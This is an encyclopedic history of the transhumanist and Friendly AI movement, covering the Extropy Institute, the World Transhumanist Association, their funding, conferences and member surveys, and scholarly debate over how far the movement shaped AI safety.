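# The transhumanist and Friendly AI movement as a public advocacy community: its organisations, money, conferences and ties to industry

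## What the movement is and how its influence can be traced

The transhumanist and Friendly AI movement is a network of people and organisations that, since the late 1980s, has argued in public for using technology to improve human beings, for taking great care in creating machines smarter than people, or for both. It began around a Californian magazine and an email list. Its members later founded associations, conferences, charities and a research institute at Oxford, partly with money from donors in the technology industry. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind now say they aim to build human-level AI, a goal that few people used to pursue seriously. Scholars disagree about how much the movement contributed to this change.

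### The main terms

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go far beyond present human limits of lifespan, intelligence and body. In the 1920s, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane argued for a version of human enhancement, which means using drugs, genes, implants or other means to improve healthy people rather than treat illness. The British biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) credits the first definition in the modern sense to Max More, a British philosopher who moved to California. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, helped to found several of the organisations he describes, so this is an insider's history.

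The singularity is a predicted point at which self-improving machines make change too fast to foresee. The mathematician John von Neumann used the word in conversation in the 1950s, and the statistician I. J. Good explained in 1965 how it could happen. He reasoned that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, could design a better machine, and that the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the idea widely known in 1993, when he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

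Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, and the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg spread it in the following decade. In *Effective Altruism* (2023), a critical study of the movement, Gleiberman argues that people switched from "singularity" to "AGI" because the older word sounded fringe. Superintelligence is Bostrom's term for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

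Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, coined the term "Friendly AI" for smarter-than-human AI designed so that its goals stay good for people. AI safety is the later, broader name for research and policy work that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Existential risk, a concept Bostrom set out in 2002, covers human extinction and any event that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth.

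Two communities took up these concerns in the 2000s and 2010s. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky founded for people interested in clear reasoning and AI risk. The philosopher William MacAskill co-founded the other, effective altruism, whose members use evidence and argument to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good. Many of them also accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority today.

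### Why the two aims went together

Good's paper already expressed both the hope and the worry in one sentence. He called the first machine to surpass human intelligence "the last invention that man need ever make", on condition that it was docile enough to show people how to control it. Bostrom's history of transhumanism leaves out the proviso when quoting the sentence, while *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of work on existential risk from AI, includes it.

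To transhumanists who wanted longer lives and better minds, a friendly superintelligence looked like the quickest way to get them. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute told donors in 2002 that smarter-than-human AI was a means of "directly solving such contemporary problems as cancer, AIDS, world hunger". Higher expectations of AI also raised the stakes of getting it wrong, because a machine with the same power and bad goals would destroy everything, including the transhumanist project.

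Bostrom turned this into an argument in a 2003 paper on what he called astronomical waste. If humanity has a probability *p* of surviving to settle space, and the settled future would contain *N* lives, the expected number of lives is *p* × *N*. Even a small rise in *p* matters more than settling space a second sooner, because it raises the expected number of lives across the whole settled future, which might last billions of years. Settling the local supercluster of galaxies one second sooner would add more than 10<sup>29</sup> lives to *N*, but that is a minute fraction of the total. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian's first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk.

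The argument depends on the total utilitarian premise that extra worthwhile lives are good in proportion to their number. A person who rejects this premise can still fear extinction for the sake of people now alive, but has much less reason to share Bostrom's view that missing a posthuman future would be a comparable disaster. Émile Torres, a transhumanist turned critic, has roughly this view in mind when describing existential risk as "tightly bound up with transhumanism from the start" in an interview with R.U. Sirius, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*.

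Scholars disagree about how sincerely transhumanists can worry about the dangers of the technologies they favour. More's definition of transhumanism includes the study of these "potential dangers". Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, replies that this understates an element of faith, because finding that the dangers outweigh the benefits would seem to contradict the ideology. That is probably too strong. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, a paper in a transhumanist journal, argues that one can think enhancement morally required while rejecting the idea of historical progress and expecting the future to go badly.

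Not everyone held both aims. The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast a singularity in 2045 and was far more confident than Vinge that people would keep control. Bostrom writes in his history that some transhumanists doubted AI would make any sudden leap, and that the case for enhancement did not depend on one.

### From boundless expansion to existential threat

More included "boundless expansion" among the principles of extropianism, his optimistic and originally libertarian form of transhumanism. The political theorist Apolline Taillandier uses the phrase for the starting point of a change in outlook in *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*. She compares libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of the posthuman future, which range from revolutionary change, through gradual improvement by the ethical use of enhancement, to the reduction of existential risk so that intelligence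 and civilisation last.

In another study, *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) ties such differences to particular technologies. She examines mainly American writing since the 1960s on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and superintelligence. She finds rival ideas of who or what brings the future about: the free individual who remakes himself, the market that organises scattered knowledge, or a rational summing of everyone's interests over the long term. She argues that all of them belong to postwar liberalism.

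Bell and Taillandier (2024), in *Cosmos-Politanism*, treat transhumanism as a body of political thought and begin its history after the First World War. Its first modern authors, Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, were British socialists who put their hopes in biology and looked to the Soviet Union as a model of a scientifically organised society. Over the century, the tradition's centre moved from socialism to liberalism and from Britain to the United States, and computing joined biology as its favoured technology. Throughout this period, most of the authors Bell and Taillandier study thought re-engineering human nature would do more good than designing better institutions, gave scientific or business elites the leading role, and put humanity as a whole, often spread through space, ahead of any nation.

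More and Bostrom represent the two liberal branches of recent decades. More rejected the state and described extropianism as "a politics of individual behaviour". Some of his circle hoped to live beyond governments' reach, at sea or in space. Bostrom wanted states to subsidise good enhancements, forbid harmful ones and act together against existential risks. He thought preventing human extinction could override a country's sovereignty.

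This disagreement affected where each side could look for funding. An extropian could expect the market to pay for life extension, because customers want it. Bostrom did not expect the market to pay for reducing existential risk, since preventing a catastrophe decades away is unlikely to earn anyone money today. Organisations founded on his view therefore seek support from donors and governments.

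The main dates are these:

- 1988: More and Tom W. Bell, then students at the University of Southern California, start the magazine *Extropy*.
- 1998: Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association.
- 2000: Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
- 2005: The Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford with Bostrom as director. It draws on a small part of a gift of more than £70 million from the technology writer James Martin, as *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, reports.
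- 2010: Three founders start the AI company DeepMind in London.
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brings AI risk to a wide audience.
- 2015: OpenAI starts work in San Francisco. The funder Open Philanthropy begins to support AI safety in earnest, and investment in the field passes $300 million by 2023.
- 2021: Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
- 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning charity, publishes an open letter that calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
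- 2024: The Future of Humanity Institute closes. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru publish their critique of "TESCREAL", their acronym for seven ideologies, transhumanism and longtermism among them, that they treat as one bundle.
- 2026: *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI, restates the view that AI safety grew from that bundle.

### What counts as evidence of influence

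Four questions can be asked about any organisation on this list: who organised it, who paid for it, who joined or worked there, and where its ideas went. The first three can be answered from charters, accounts and staff lists. Influence mostly concerns the fourth, for which the evidence varies in strength.

Shared staff show a route by which ideas could have travelled. Grants show that a funder wanted some work done, though the recipient might have done it anyway. Citations show that an author knew of a text or wanted to appear to know it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped AI research by who writes papers with whom instead of by citations, which they considered a noisy and imperfect signal of how people receive ideas. Wording in a law or a company document is better evidence when it is peculiar to one source, such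 as a definition copied from a particular paper, than when it is a common term like "safety".

Two writers' use of the same unusual phrase may not show that one influenced the other. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) traces influence partly by counting keywords. Its author found a 2013 paper with "suffering subroutines" in the title, a phrase others in the field also used, but could not tell whether this was borrowing or coincidence.

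The worry about dangerous machines is even harder to trace to one source. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, discusses a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that the "dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines improved. An engineer who has the same fear today may have got it from Yudkowsky, from Wiener, from a film, or from watching the systems at work. Hiring is also ambiguous evidence of influence, because a company that employs a former member of the movement may have learned its views from that person, or may have hired them because its founders already held those views.

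A claim that one group caused another's actions therefore needs more evidence than a resemblance. The supposed cause must come before the effect. There should also be a record of contact, such as a grant letter, a documented meeting or testimony from someone involved, and some reason to think the second group would have acted differently without the first.

Dates need checking because published accounts can get them wrong. Farman (2022) writes in *Transhumanism*, an encyclopedia entry, that the dissolution of More's Extropy Institute led to the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. But Bostrom, writing in 2005, names the Institute's current president, which implies that it still existed then. The Oxford gift is on record, but the evidence that Bostrom won Martin over at a university dinner is weak, since the profile that tells the story calls it "lore".

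### Continuation or separate field

The movement's influence is hardest to trace in AI safety as a whole. Gleiberman makes the most sweeping claim about it. She calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" and argues that talk of safety made an old programme respectable without changing its goals. She can point to the same people and the same list of aims in documents twenty years apart. Her evidence for a deliberate strategy includes a 2002 paper in which the sociologist James Hughes, a leader of the World Transhumanist Association, urged transhumanists to win public support by embracing safety rules and fair access. But people also change their minds, and Burden and colleagues note that Yudkowsky considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete and that his institute turned from trying to build advanced AI to studying its dangers.

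*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) makes the narrower claim that an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, formed when circles interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk merged. Its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations. This claim could be true even if few members care about human enhancement.

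By contrast, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers in *AI Safety for Everyone* and concluded that AI safety research is a natural extension of ordinary safety engineering, the discipline used to make aircraft and medicines safe. Of their eight groups of papers, the largest dealt with noisy data and outliers, which can make a system fail. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", includes work on whether an AI would let people correct it, a question close to Yudkowsky's.

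The two studies examined different sources. Ahmed and colleagues looked at web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, where a community with a common outlook is easiest to see. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched databases of mainly peer-reviewed work up to November 2023 for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" matches a lot of ordinary engineering research. They acknowledge that their review leaves out LessWrong and most preprints. This is a serious gap here because researchers worried about existential risk built much of their intellectual life outside academia, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes.

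Several writers describe AI safety as having mixed origins. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) says the field is motivated by both old worries about a singularity and the newer use of machine learning in critical infrastructure. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces both AI safety and AI ethics to safety engineering and the ethics of technology, but it traces early alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Roytburg and Miller also trace the start of AI safety to those two, and say a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned Bostrom and Yudkowsky's concerns into a technical programme.

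Part of the disagreement is over what "AI safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that treating the field as a branch of engineering excludes projects that aim to prevent harm from AI by other methods. If the term covers all work on making AI systems reliable, most of that work owes nothing to transhumanism. The transhumanist origins are well documented if the term means the people and funders who organised around the danger of superintelligence, though it is unclear how many of these people still want what the transhumanists wanted.

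## The Extropy Institute, 1988 to 2006

In the Reason interview *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About Transhumanism and the Singularity…*, the magazine editor R.U. Sirius credits the extropians with turning transhumanism into an organised movement. Their founder, Max More, grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, where he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American cryonics organisation. He then began his doctorate in California, where he met Tom Bell. In January 1988 Bell, who wrote as T.O. Morrow, proposed the word "extropy" for the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down.

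### A magazine, an email list and five conferences

More and Bell printed 50 copies of the first issue of *Extropy* in the late summer of 1988, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical essay by an AI researcher who knew several members. Sixteen more issues followed by 1996, and the magazine moved to the web in 1997. The index in Reboil's *Extropy* lists six articles by J. Storrs Hall, a writer on nanotechnology, four by the computer scientist Nick Szabo, and two each by the programmer Hal Finney and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The subjects included smart drugs, cryonics, private law and electronic money.

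The institute grew out of the magazine. Its own documents date the founding to 1988, 1990 or 1992, though 1992 is probably the year of legal incorporation. More (2001) confirmed in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation* that Perry Metzger, a computer security specialist, started the email list in 1991. Hughes (2002) writes in *The Politics of Transhumanism* that most people who called themselves extropians took part only through the list and never met another member.

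*The Tomorrow People* (McClellan 1995), an Observer cover story, gives about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people on the list. Later figures differ widely. Goertzel gives the magazine several thousand subscribers, while Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* puts the list at about 100 people. McClellan's figures are probably the best, since he collected them at the time while visiting the organisers, who had no reason to understate the group's size.

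People could join by sending an email or a cheque. Many members came through cryonics, including Regina Pancake, who built props for science fiction films and, after a car crash, signed up to be frozen. Some took new names, such as Jay Prime Positive and Mark Plus. Newcomers didn't need credentials to rise, because good writing on the list could lead to the magazine, a conference talk or a post in the institute. Romana Machado, who fixed bugs in Apple's handheld computer, wrote a web essay called "Five Things You Can Do to Fight Entropy Now" and gave a talk with the same title at the first conference. *The Future Is Extropian* (2025), a summary of an autobiographical essay, describes how one member rose from administrator of the list in 1996 to director of the institute from 2001 to 2004.

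Hughes reports that some women left the list because of its "adolescent, hyper-masculine style of argumentation". In a poll of the list in early 2002, more than 80% of respondents were men and more than half were under 30.

The first three conferences, called Extro, each had a well-known technologist as main speaker, according to the programmes in Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits*. Moravec spoke in 1994, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, in 1995, and Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, in 1997. The 1999 meeting at Berkeley covered ageing and genetic engineering. Ray Kurzweil gave the keynote at the last one, in San Jose in 2001.

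### Members' dues and old debts

The institute was funded mainly by small sums from its members and was "just scraping by" when McClellan visited. In March 1997 an ordinary American member paid $30 a year, according to More's *Extropy Institute information* (1997). At that rate, 360 members would have brought in $10,800. By November the price was $95, and a benefactor's membership was $750 for one year. More's *Extropy Institute* (1997) reported that 165 people had attended the third conference.

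The higher price does not seem to have worked. When More (1999) appealed for money in *Extropy Institute needs you!*, the ordinary rate was back down to $55. Almost 1,000 people had taken up a free electronic membership, but fewer people were paying than three years before. He thought this was probably because the institute gave away most of its information. The institute was also paying substantial interest on old debts, although many extropians had done well out of that year's strong job and stock markets. Six months earlier, in *META*, More (1999) had told the list that volunteer labour "does not work well". He was looking forward to a quieter period when his other work would drop to 50 hours a week.

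Of that year's donors, More thanked Brian Atkins most. Atkins paid for work on the website and soon helped Eliezer Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky had been studying the Extropy Institute as a model. In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the list how such institutes incorporated and where they found their first funders. By 2001 his institute was sponsoring Extro 5, along with Kurzweil's website and More's employer, ManyWorlds.

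In a later comment on The Roots of Progress, a website about technological progress, More wrote that "two graduate students" with "no money" had started the institute, before Silicon Valley "gave millions to organizations that grew out of our movement". An essay on Philosophy for Life reports that Elon Musk put $10 million into AI safety, which equals more than 900 years of dues from 360 members at the early 1997 rate. The same essay says effective altruism has raised over $50 billion, but that total seems to include fortunes that donors have pledged as well as money they have given.

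### The principles and their politics

Max More set out the group's philosophy in a list of Extropian Principles, which he revised throughout the 1990s. The early version had five: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Boundless expansion meant seeking an unlimited lifespan and greater intelligence, and removing political and biological limits on people. Spontaneous order drew on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets can coordinate people without anyone in charge.

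The founders applied this last principle even to law and the environment. In 1991 *Extropy* published Bell's "Privately Produced Law", on the idea that competing private bodies could make and enforce law. More told McClellan that private owners would take better care of the oceans and the air, because at present "anybody can pollute them without having to pay for it".

*The Extropian Principles* (More 1998) softened the politics. This version had seven principles, and "open society" and "self-direction" replaced spontaneous order. An open society has free speech, the rule of law and decentralised power, which leaves room for a state. More now denied that extropianism was libertarian. Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* accepted that a member might want government subsidies for basic science, but said there could be no socialist extropians.

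Hughes doubted the revision had changed many minds. In the 2002 poll, 56% of respondents chose "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance", and another 15% chose other views that mostly favoured a minimal state. More's recommended reading still included Hayek and the anarcho-capitalist David Friedman. Hughes was a rival who wanted a democratic transhumanism, but the poll supports his view. He also thought libertarians liked the idea of a singularity because it would arrive without any collective action. On average, respondents to the same poll expected the next breakthrough that would radically reshape humanity's future to come in 2017.

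### The proactionary principle

By 2001 the institute was worried about organised opposition to biotechnology, and it described Extro 5 as part of a "cultural counter-offensive". In February 2004 it held a two-week online meeting, the Vital Progress Summit, to answer a report by President Bush's bioethics council. More's proactionary principle came out of that meeting. He wrote it as a reply to the precautionary principle, under which decision makers should guard against possible harm before scientists have settled whether it will occur.

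The precautionary principle has weaker and stronger forms. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, applies it only to "serious or irreversible damage" and calls for cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, written by supporters of the principle, covers any threat to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the new activity.

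In *The Proactionary Principle*, More moves the burden of proof to those who want restrictions, because he thinks the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity. He says they should rely on science rather than popular fears, deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, and judge natural and technological risks by the same standard. They should also count the benefits that people lose when a technology is abandoned. More would consider a restriction only where the possible harm is severe and reasonably probable, and he would keep the restriction in proportion to that harm.

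More makes six objections to the precautionary principle. He argues that it assumes the worst case, draws attention away from known dangers such as hunger and infection, and overlooks the harm regulation can do by making countries poorer and therefore less healthy. He also argues that it ignores the benefits of technology, puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, and departs from the common law, which makes people pay for foreseeable injuries they cause instead of forbidding the activity in advance.

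The two principles differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. A regulator following Wingspread would then hold a new chemical back, while one following More would let it be sold. Several of More's objections are much weaker against Rio than against Wingspread, because Rio already applies only to threats of serious harm and takes cost into account. More's preference for compensation and repair works only if the damage can be repaired and someone is left to pay for it.

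The principle fits awkwardly with Nick Bostrom's concern about existential risk. It ranks hypothetical and distant threats below proven and immediate ones, and most of the catastrophes Bostrom describes are hypothetical and distant. But it also gives priority to irreversible harms, so a reader worried about existential risk could find support in More's text.

### Did extropians create Bitcoin?

In his comment on The Roots of Progress, More was replying to a writer who thought the extropians had disbanded without directly accomplishing much. More wrote that "Hal Finney and several other extropians created Bitcoin", a form of digital money that works without a bank or government. But nobody has established who launched Bitcoin in early 2009 under the name Satoshi Nakamoto.

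The extropians wanted something like Bitcoin because money outside state control would give individuals more freedom from the state. In 1995 *Extropy* published a thought experiment about a private bank that would issue a digital currency called "Hayeks", with the economist's portrait on it, according to the website Bitcoin Institute. Three people on the extropian list later designed forerunners of Bitcoin. The cryptographer Wei Dai designed b-money, Szabo designed bit gold, and Finney designed reusable proofs of work (tokens that show a computer has done a calculation that takes a lot of computing power). All three have denied being Nakamoto, according to CryptoCoinsNews.

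Before publishing the Bitcoin paper, Nakamoto wrote to Dai to ask how to cite b-money. Dai told him about bit gold, which the draft did not mention. Nakamoto then announced Bitcoin on a cryptography list run by Metzger, who had started the extropian list 17 years earlier. Finney received the first Bitcoin transaction, and the Human Rights Foundation describes him as the first person to help the project.

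However, most of these people also belonged to another community, the cypherpunks, who wanted to use encryption to protect privacy from governments. The Bitcoin Annotated, a website on Bitcoin's history, notes that Dai posted b-money to the cypherpunks' list in 1998. Adam Back had posted Hashcash, an earlier proof-of-work system, there the year before. Nakamoto could have learned all he needed from the cypherpunks without reading anything by More. The evidence therefore supports the claim that extropians designed some of Bitcoin's closest forerunners and gave it early help, but they created Bitcoin only if Nakamoto was one of them.

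### AI and philosophy

More's claim that extropians "developed AI and neural nets" is much weaker. Researchers were building artificial neural networks in the 1950s, and Minsky had been famous for decades when he spoke at Extro 2. Extropians contributed more to the early debate about what very capable AI would do. A 1997 panel with Minsky and the economist Robin Hanson discussed whether such AI would arrive gradually or suddenly. A 2001 panel with Yudkowsky and the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg was titled "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence". Posts to the list from 1996 already cover many of today's arguments about AI and extinction.

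At least one personal link connects the extropians to the AI industry. The list administrator in *The Future Is Extropian* worked at a2i2, an AI company, from 2001 to 2003 with Peter Voss, a regular Extro panellist, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. This is evidence that they knew each other but does not show that Legg got his ambitions from the extropians.

The case for the institute's influence is stronger in philosophy. Bostrom joined the list in 1996 as a postgraduate in London, and two years later helped found a rival association with the same broad aims. Philosophy for Life says the list converted him to transhumanism. Hanson used the magazine to develop his proposal for "idea futures", markets in which people bet on disputed claims, and other members built a working version on the web.

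Membership of the list is by itself weak evidence that the list influenced someone's later work. Julian Assange was also a member, but More does not include WikiLeaks among the list's achievements. The list attracted able young programmers who were already interested in cryptography, AI and escaping government control, and some of them would probably have done the same work without it.

### Outside opinion and the closing of the institute

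The headline on McClellan's article called the extropians a "cult", but he had heard scientists in respectable American laboratories discuss the same ideas. Other writers were harsher. Paulina Borsook, a contributor to *Wired*, debated More online in 1996 and accused him of selfishness, elitism and escapism. The following year, the critic Mark Dery wrote of "body-loathing". McClellan had earlier made a similar charge, and More had replied that people who uploaded their minds to computers would want new bodies.

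Goertzel was more troubled by the group's attitude to people who could not keep up. He quoted Moravec's remark to Dery that humans would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He acknowledged that More hoped for a benevolent superman, but found it suspicious that extropians said so little about how the benefits would reach everyone else.

The Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group critical of human genetic engineering, noted that several mainstream scientists had taken part in the institute's events, and named Calvin Harley, chief scientist of the biotechnology company Geron. The programme for the 1999 conference also lists Judith Campisi and Cynthia Kenyon, both leading researchers on ageing. The three scientists' talks were about cells, hormones and worms, so their presence is weak evidence that they shared the institute's aims.

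The institute closed in May 2006. Its president, the artist Natasha Vita-More, who is married to More, announced the closure in Extropy Institute's *Next Steps* (2006). She wrote that the board considered the mission "essentially completed" and had voted unanimously to close. The board wanted to focus on promoting the proactionary principle, and the website would become a library. Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes*, written by a sympathiser, accepted this account and praised the institute's "ground-breaking intellectual work".

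A lack of money probably contributed to the closure as well. A board member from that time, writing for the Lifeboat Foundation, says the institute had little financial support when it closed. The achievements listed in Vita-More's letter include neither a second Vital Progress Summit, planned for the winter of 2005, nor a sixth Extro conference that had been in preparation. Max More later ran Alcor for a decade.

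## The World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+

In early 1998 Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce, a utilitarian who wanted to use drugs and genetic engineering to abolish suffering in people and animals. According to Bostrom's history of the movement, the founders wanted a general organisation for transhumanists of all political views and a "more mature and academically respectable form of transhumanism", without the cultishness that critics had seen in earlier groups. The association took the name Humanity+ in 2008 and still exists, though it is now small.

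### Making transhumanism respectable

Bostrom and several dozen collaborators in Europe and America began by writing two documents. The Transhumanist Declaration was a one-page statement of shared principles, and the much longer Transhumanist FAQ answered likely questions and objections. Bostrom produced the FAQ with large contributions from Pearce, Max More, Anders Sandberg and the American disability rights activist Kathryn Aegis, and more than fifty people commented on the drafts.

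*The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) finds the Declaration distinctly less libertarian than More's Extropian Principles. The Declaration warns that advanced technologies could drive intelligent life extinct, a danger Hughes thought extropians usually dismissed. It calls for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented", which implies some kind of government. It also commits transhumanists to the well-being of all sentient beings, including animals and artificial minds, and declines to support any political party.

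The FAQ accepted that enhancement could widen inequality, since rich people might buy greater intelligence first and then use it to grow even richer. It opposed banning enhancement on those grounds, but suggested that a society unhappy with the result could raise taxes and offer genetic enhancements through social security.

The association also started a scholarly journal, the Journal of Transhumanism, later renamed the Journal of Evolution and Technology. Bostrom published his paper introducing the concept of existential risk there. The concept later became central to AI safety, and it is the best-documented case of an idea spreading from the association to a much wider public. However, Bostrom himself did most to spread it, and he would probably have published the paper in another journal if this one hadn't existed.

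For its first few years the association had little formal structure. That changed after November 2001, when Bostrom met James Hughes, who taught at Trinity College in Connecticut, and Mark Walker, a Toronto philosopher who edited the journal. Hughes became secretary, and the association adopted a constitution, elected a board with Bostrom as chair and registered as a non-profit company. By early 2002 it had 1,500 "basic members", and local groups were forming in two dozen cities. The Extropy Institute, which had at first been wary, joined as an affiliate. Membership reached about 3,000 in 2005, across more than 100 countries, and about 5,000 in 2007.

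To be respectable, the association also had to decide whom to keep out. In 2000 Hughes revealed that one site in a "webring", a chain of linked websites about transhumanism, carried neo-Nazi propaganda and called for compulsory eugenics. Most people in the ring abhorred the site's Nazism but disagreed about expelling it, and the ring's owner closed the whole ring instead. In a February 2002 vote, the association declared any doctrine of racial supremacy incompatible with transhumanism and turned away UFO cults.

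By 2006 the association, which was run entirely by volunteers, had three campaigns. Hughes described them to Devine (2006) in *Natasha Interviews Dr. James Hughes, PhD (2006)*. The first sought legal recognition of a right to enhancement. It also aimed to base legal rights on personhood instead of membership of the human species, so that great apes would have them too. The second pressed the US National Institutes of Health to fund research on slowing ageing. The third encouraged members to write letters, protest and organise boycotts when films or books portrayed enhancement offensively.

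The association became the movement's public face. The Danish Council on Ethics (2007), an official advisory body, called it the transhumanists' main platform. Bell and Taillandier credit philosophers at leading universities, above all Oxford, with giving transhumanism scholarly credibility. Bostrom chaired the association while he worked at Oxford, but it is hard to say how much of his colleagues' interest in transhumanism was due to the association.

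Its events could fall short of academic standards. A writer for The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, attended a Humanity+ conference whose organisers accepted questions only through Twitter. The talks ran late, so the organisers skipped every question session, and people in the audience began shouting comments at the speakers.

### Who joined

The association surveyed its members several times. According to Hughes's Metanexus essay *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views*, more than 1,100 members answered the surveys of 2004 and 2005, and about 45% of them lived in the United States. The association had about 3,000 members at the time, so nearly two thirds answered neither survey, or more if some people answered both.

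Hughes wanted to find ten statements that people could use to tell whether they were transhumanists. In 2005, 95% of respondents thought people had a right to use technology to extend their abilities, and 80% thought it would be good for people to be able to live for hundreds of years. Some 78% would consider having their minds uploaded to a computer if they had no other way to continue as a conscious person. About 62% were secular and 24% were religious or spiritual. The agreement about enhancement is unsurprising among people who had joined an association to promote it. The number of religious or spiritual respondents is more informative, because many members thought transhumanism and theism were incompatible.

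The association published its third survey, from 2007, in January 2008. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, reported for the Center for Genetics and Society that 90% of respondents were men, but gave no sample size. Almost a third expected new technologies to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040", and only 46% believed humans and posthumans could live together in one society. Reynolds concluded that a large minority of members were happy to promote technologies they expected to have dramatic and harmful effects.

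That reading goes too far, because a person can expect an upheaval and work on the technologies involved hoping to make it less harmful, as Eliezer Yudkowsky did. Some respondents may also have taken "cataclysmic" to mean only "enormous". The 54% who did not say that humans and posthumans could coexist may include people who were unsure. Still, the result shows that many members were less cheerful about the future than the association's publicity.

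A later survey, *Transhumanists* (Pellissier, 2012), also reached non-members. It collected 818 responses to 49 questions between 10 and 18 July 2012, with money from Terasem Movement, which promotes life extension. Again, 90% of respondents were men. More than half were under 30, 85% were white, and 28% worked in computing or mathematics. More than half predicted that accelerating progress would lead to a singularity within 50 to 100 years, while fewer than 4% predicted human extinction within a century.

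Pellissier found respondents mainly through two transhumanists, David Orban and Alex Lightman, who told their followers about the survey. Their lists totalled about 20,500 accounts, so 818 answers would be a response rate of 4%, not counting people who saw the notices on two websites. The editor of another futurist site refused to post a link because of concerns about privacy and the survey's methods.

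All these samples were self-selected, and keen or opinionated people are more likely to reply. Such surveys can show that a group contains religious members, socialists or people who want to be uploaded, but not precisely what share of the group they make up. If male members were twice as likely as female members to respond, a sample that is 90% male would come from a membership that is 82% male. For the true membership to be half female, men would have to be nine times as likely to respond. The surveys are therefore good evidence that most members were men, but poor evidence that the exact figure was 90%. The agreement between the 2007 and 2012 results adds less than it seems to, since both surveys could have had the same bias.

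The political results need the same caution. Hughes has written that left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one in the association's surveys of 2003, 2005 and 2007. In the Terasem survey, 54% of respondents chose "liberal", "socialist" or "Marxist" and 27% chose "libertarian", which is also about two to one. But more than half of respondents on the extropian list in 2002 had chosen libertarian or anarchist labels. The association, or at least its surveys, had apparently attracted a different group of people.

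### Left against libertarian

Hughes set out the left's programme, which he called democratic transhumanism, in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He wanted governments to make enhancement technologies safe and available to everyone, while individuals kept control over their own bodies. He and Bostrom founded a think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), in 2004 by Bostrom's account and 2005 by Hughes's. Its supporters came to call themselves technoprogressives.

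Libertarians disliked the book but took it seriously. Reason's *Trans-Human Expressway*, a review subtitled "Why libertarians will win the future", called it "remarkably interesting yet wrongheaded". The reviewer agreed with Hughes that the main political conflict of the century would be between transhumanists and people who opposed changing human nature. Having a common enemy probably helped keep the two sides in one association for as long as it did.

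Some of the anger was about how Hughes described his opponents. In an early version of his 2002 paper, he wrote that most extropians had adopted a "millennial apocalyptic" belief in the singularity, and this helped explain why they took the dangers of technology so lightly. Yudkowsky objected on the extropian list that the phrase was prejudicial and that Hughes had not justified it. Yudkowsky had a point, because he believed in a singularity and had built his institute around its dangers.

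Hughes also had critics to his left. Amor Mundi's *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009), a blog post by a fellow supporter of a basic income, accused him of presenting that policy as part of transhumanism when only a "vanishingly small minority" of transhumanists supported it. The surveys make it unlikely that the transhumanist left as a whole was that small, but respondents who chose "liberal" or "socialist" did not necessarily support a basic income.

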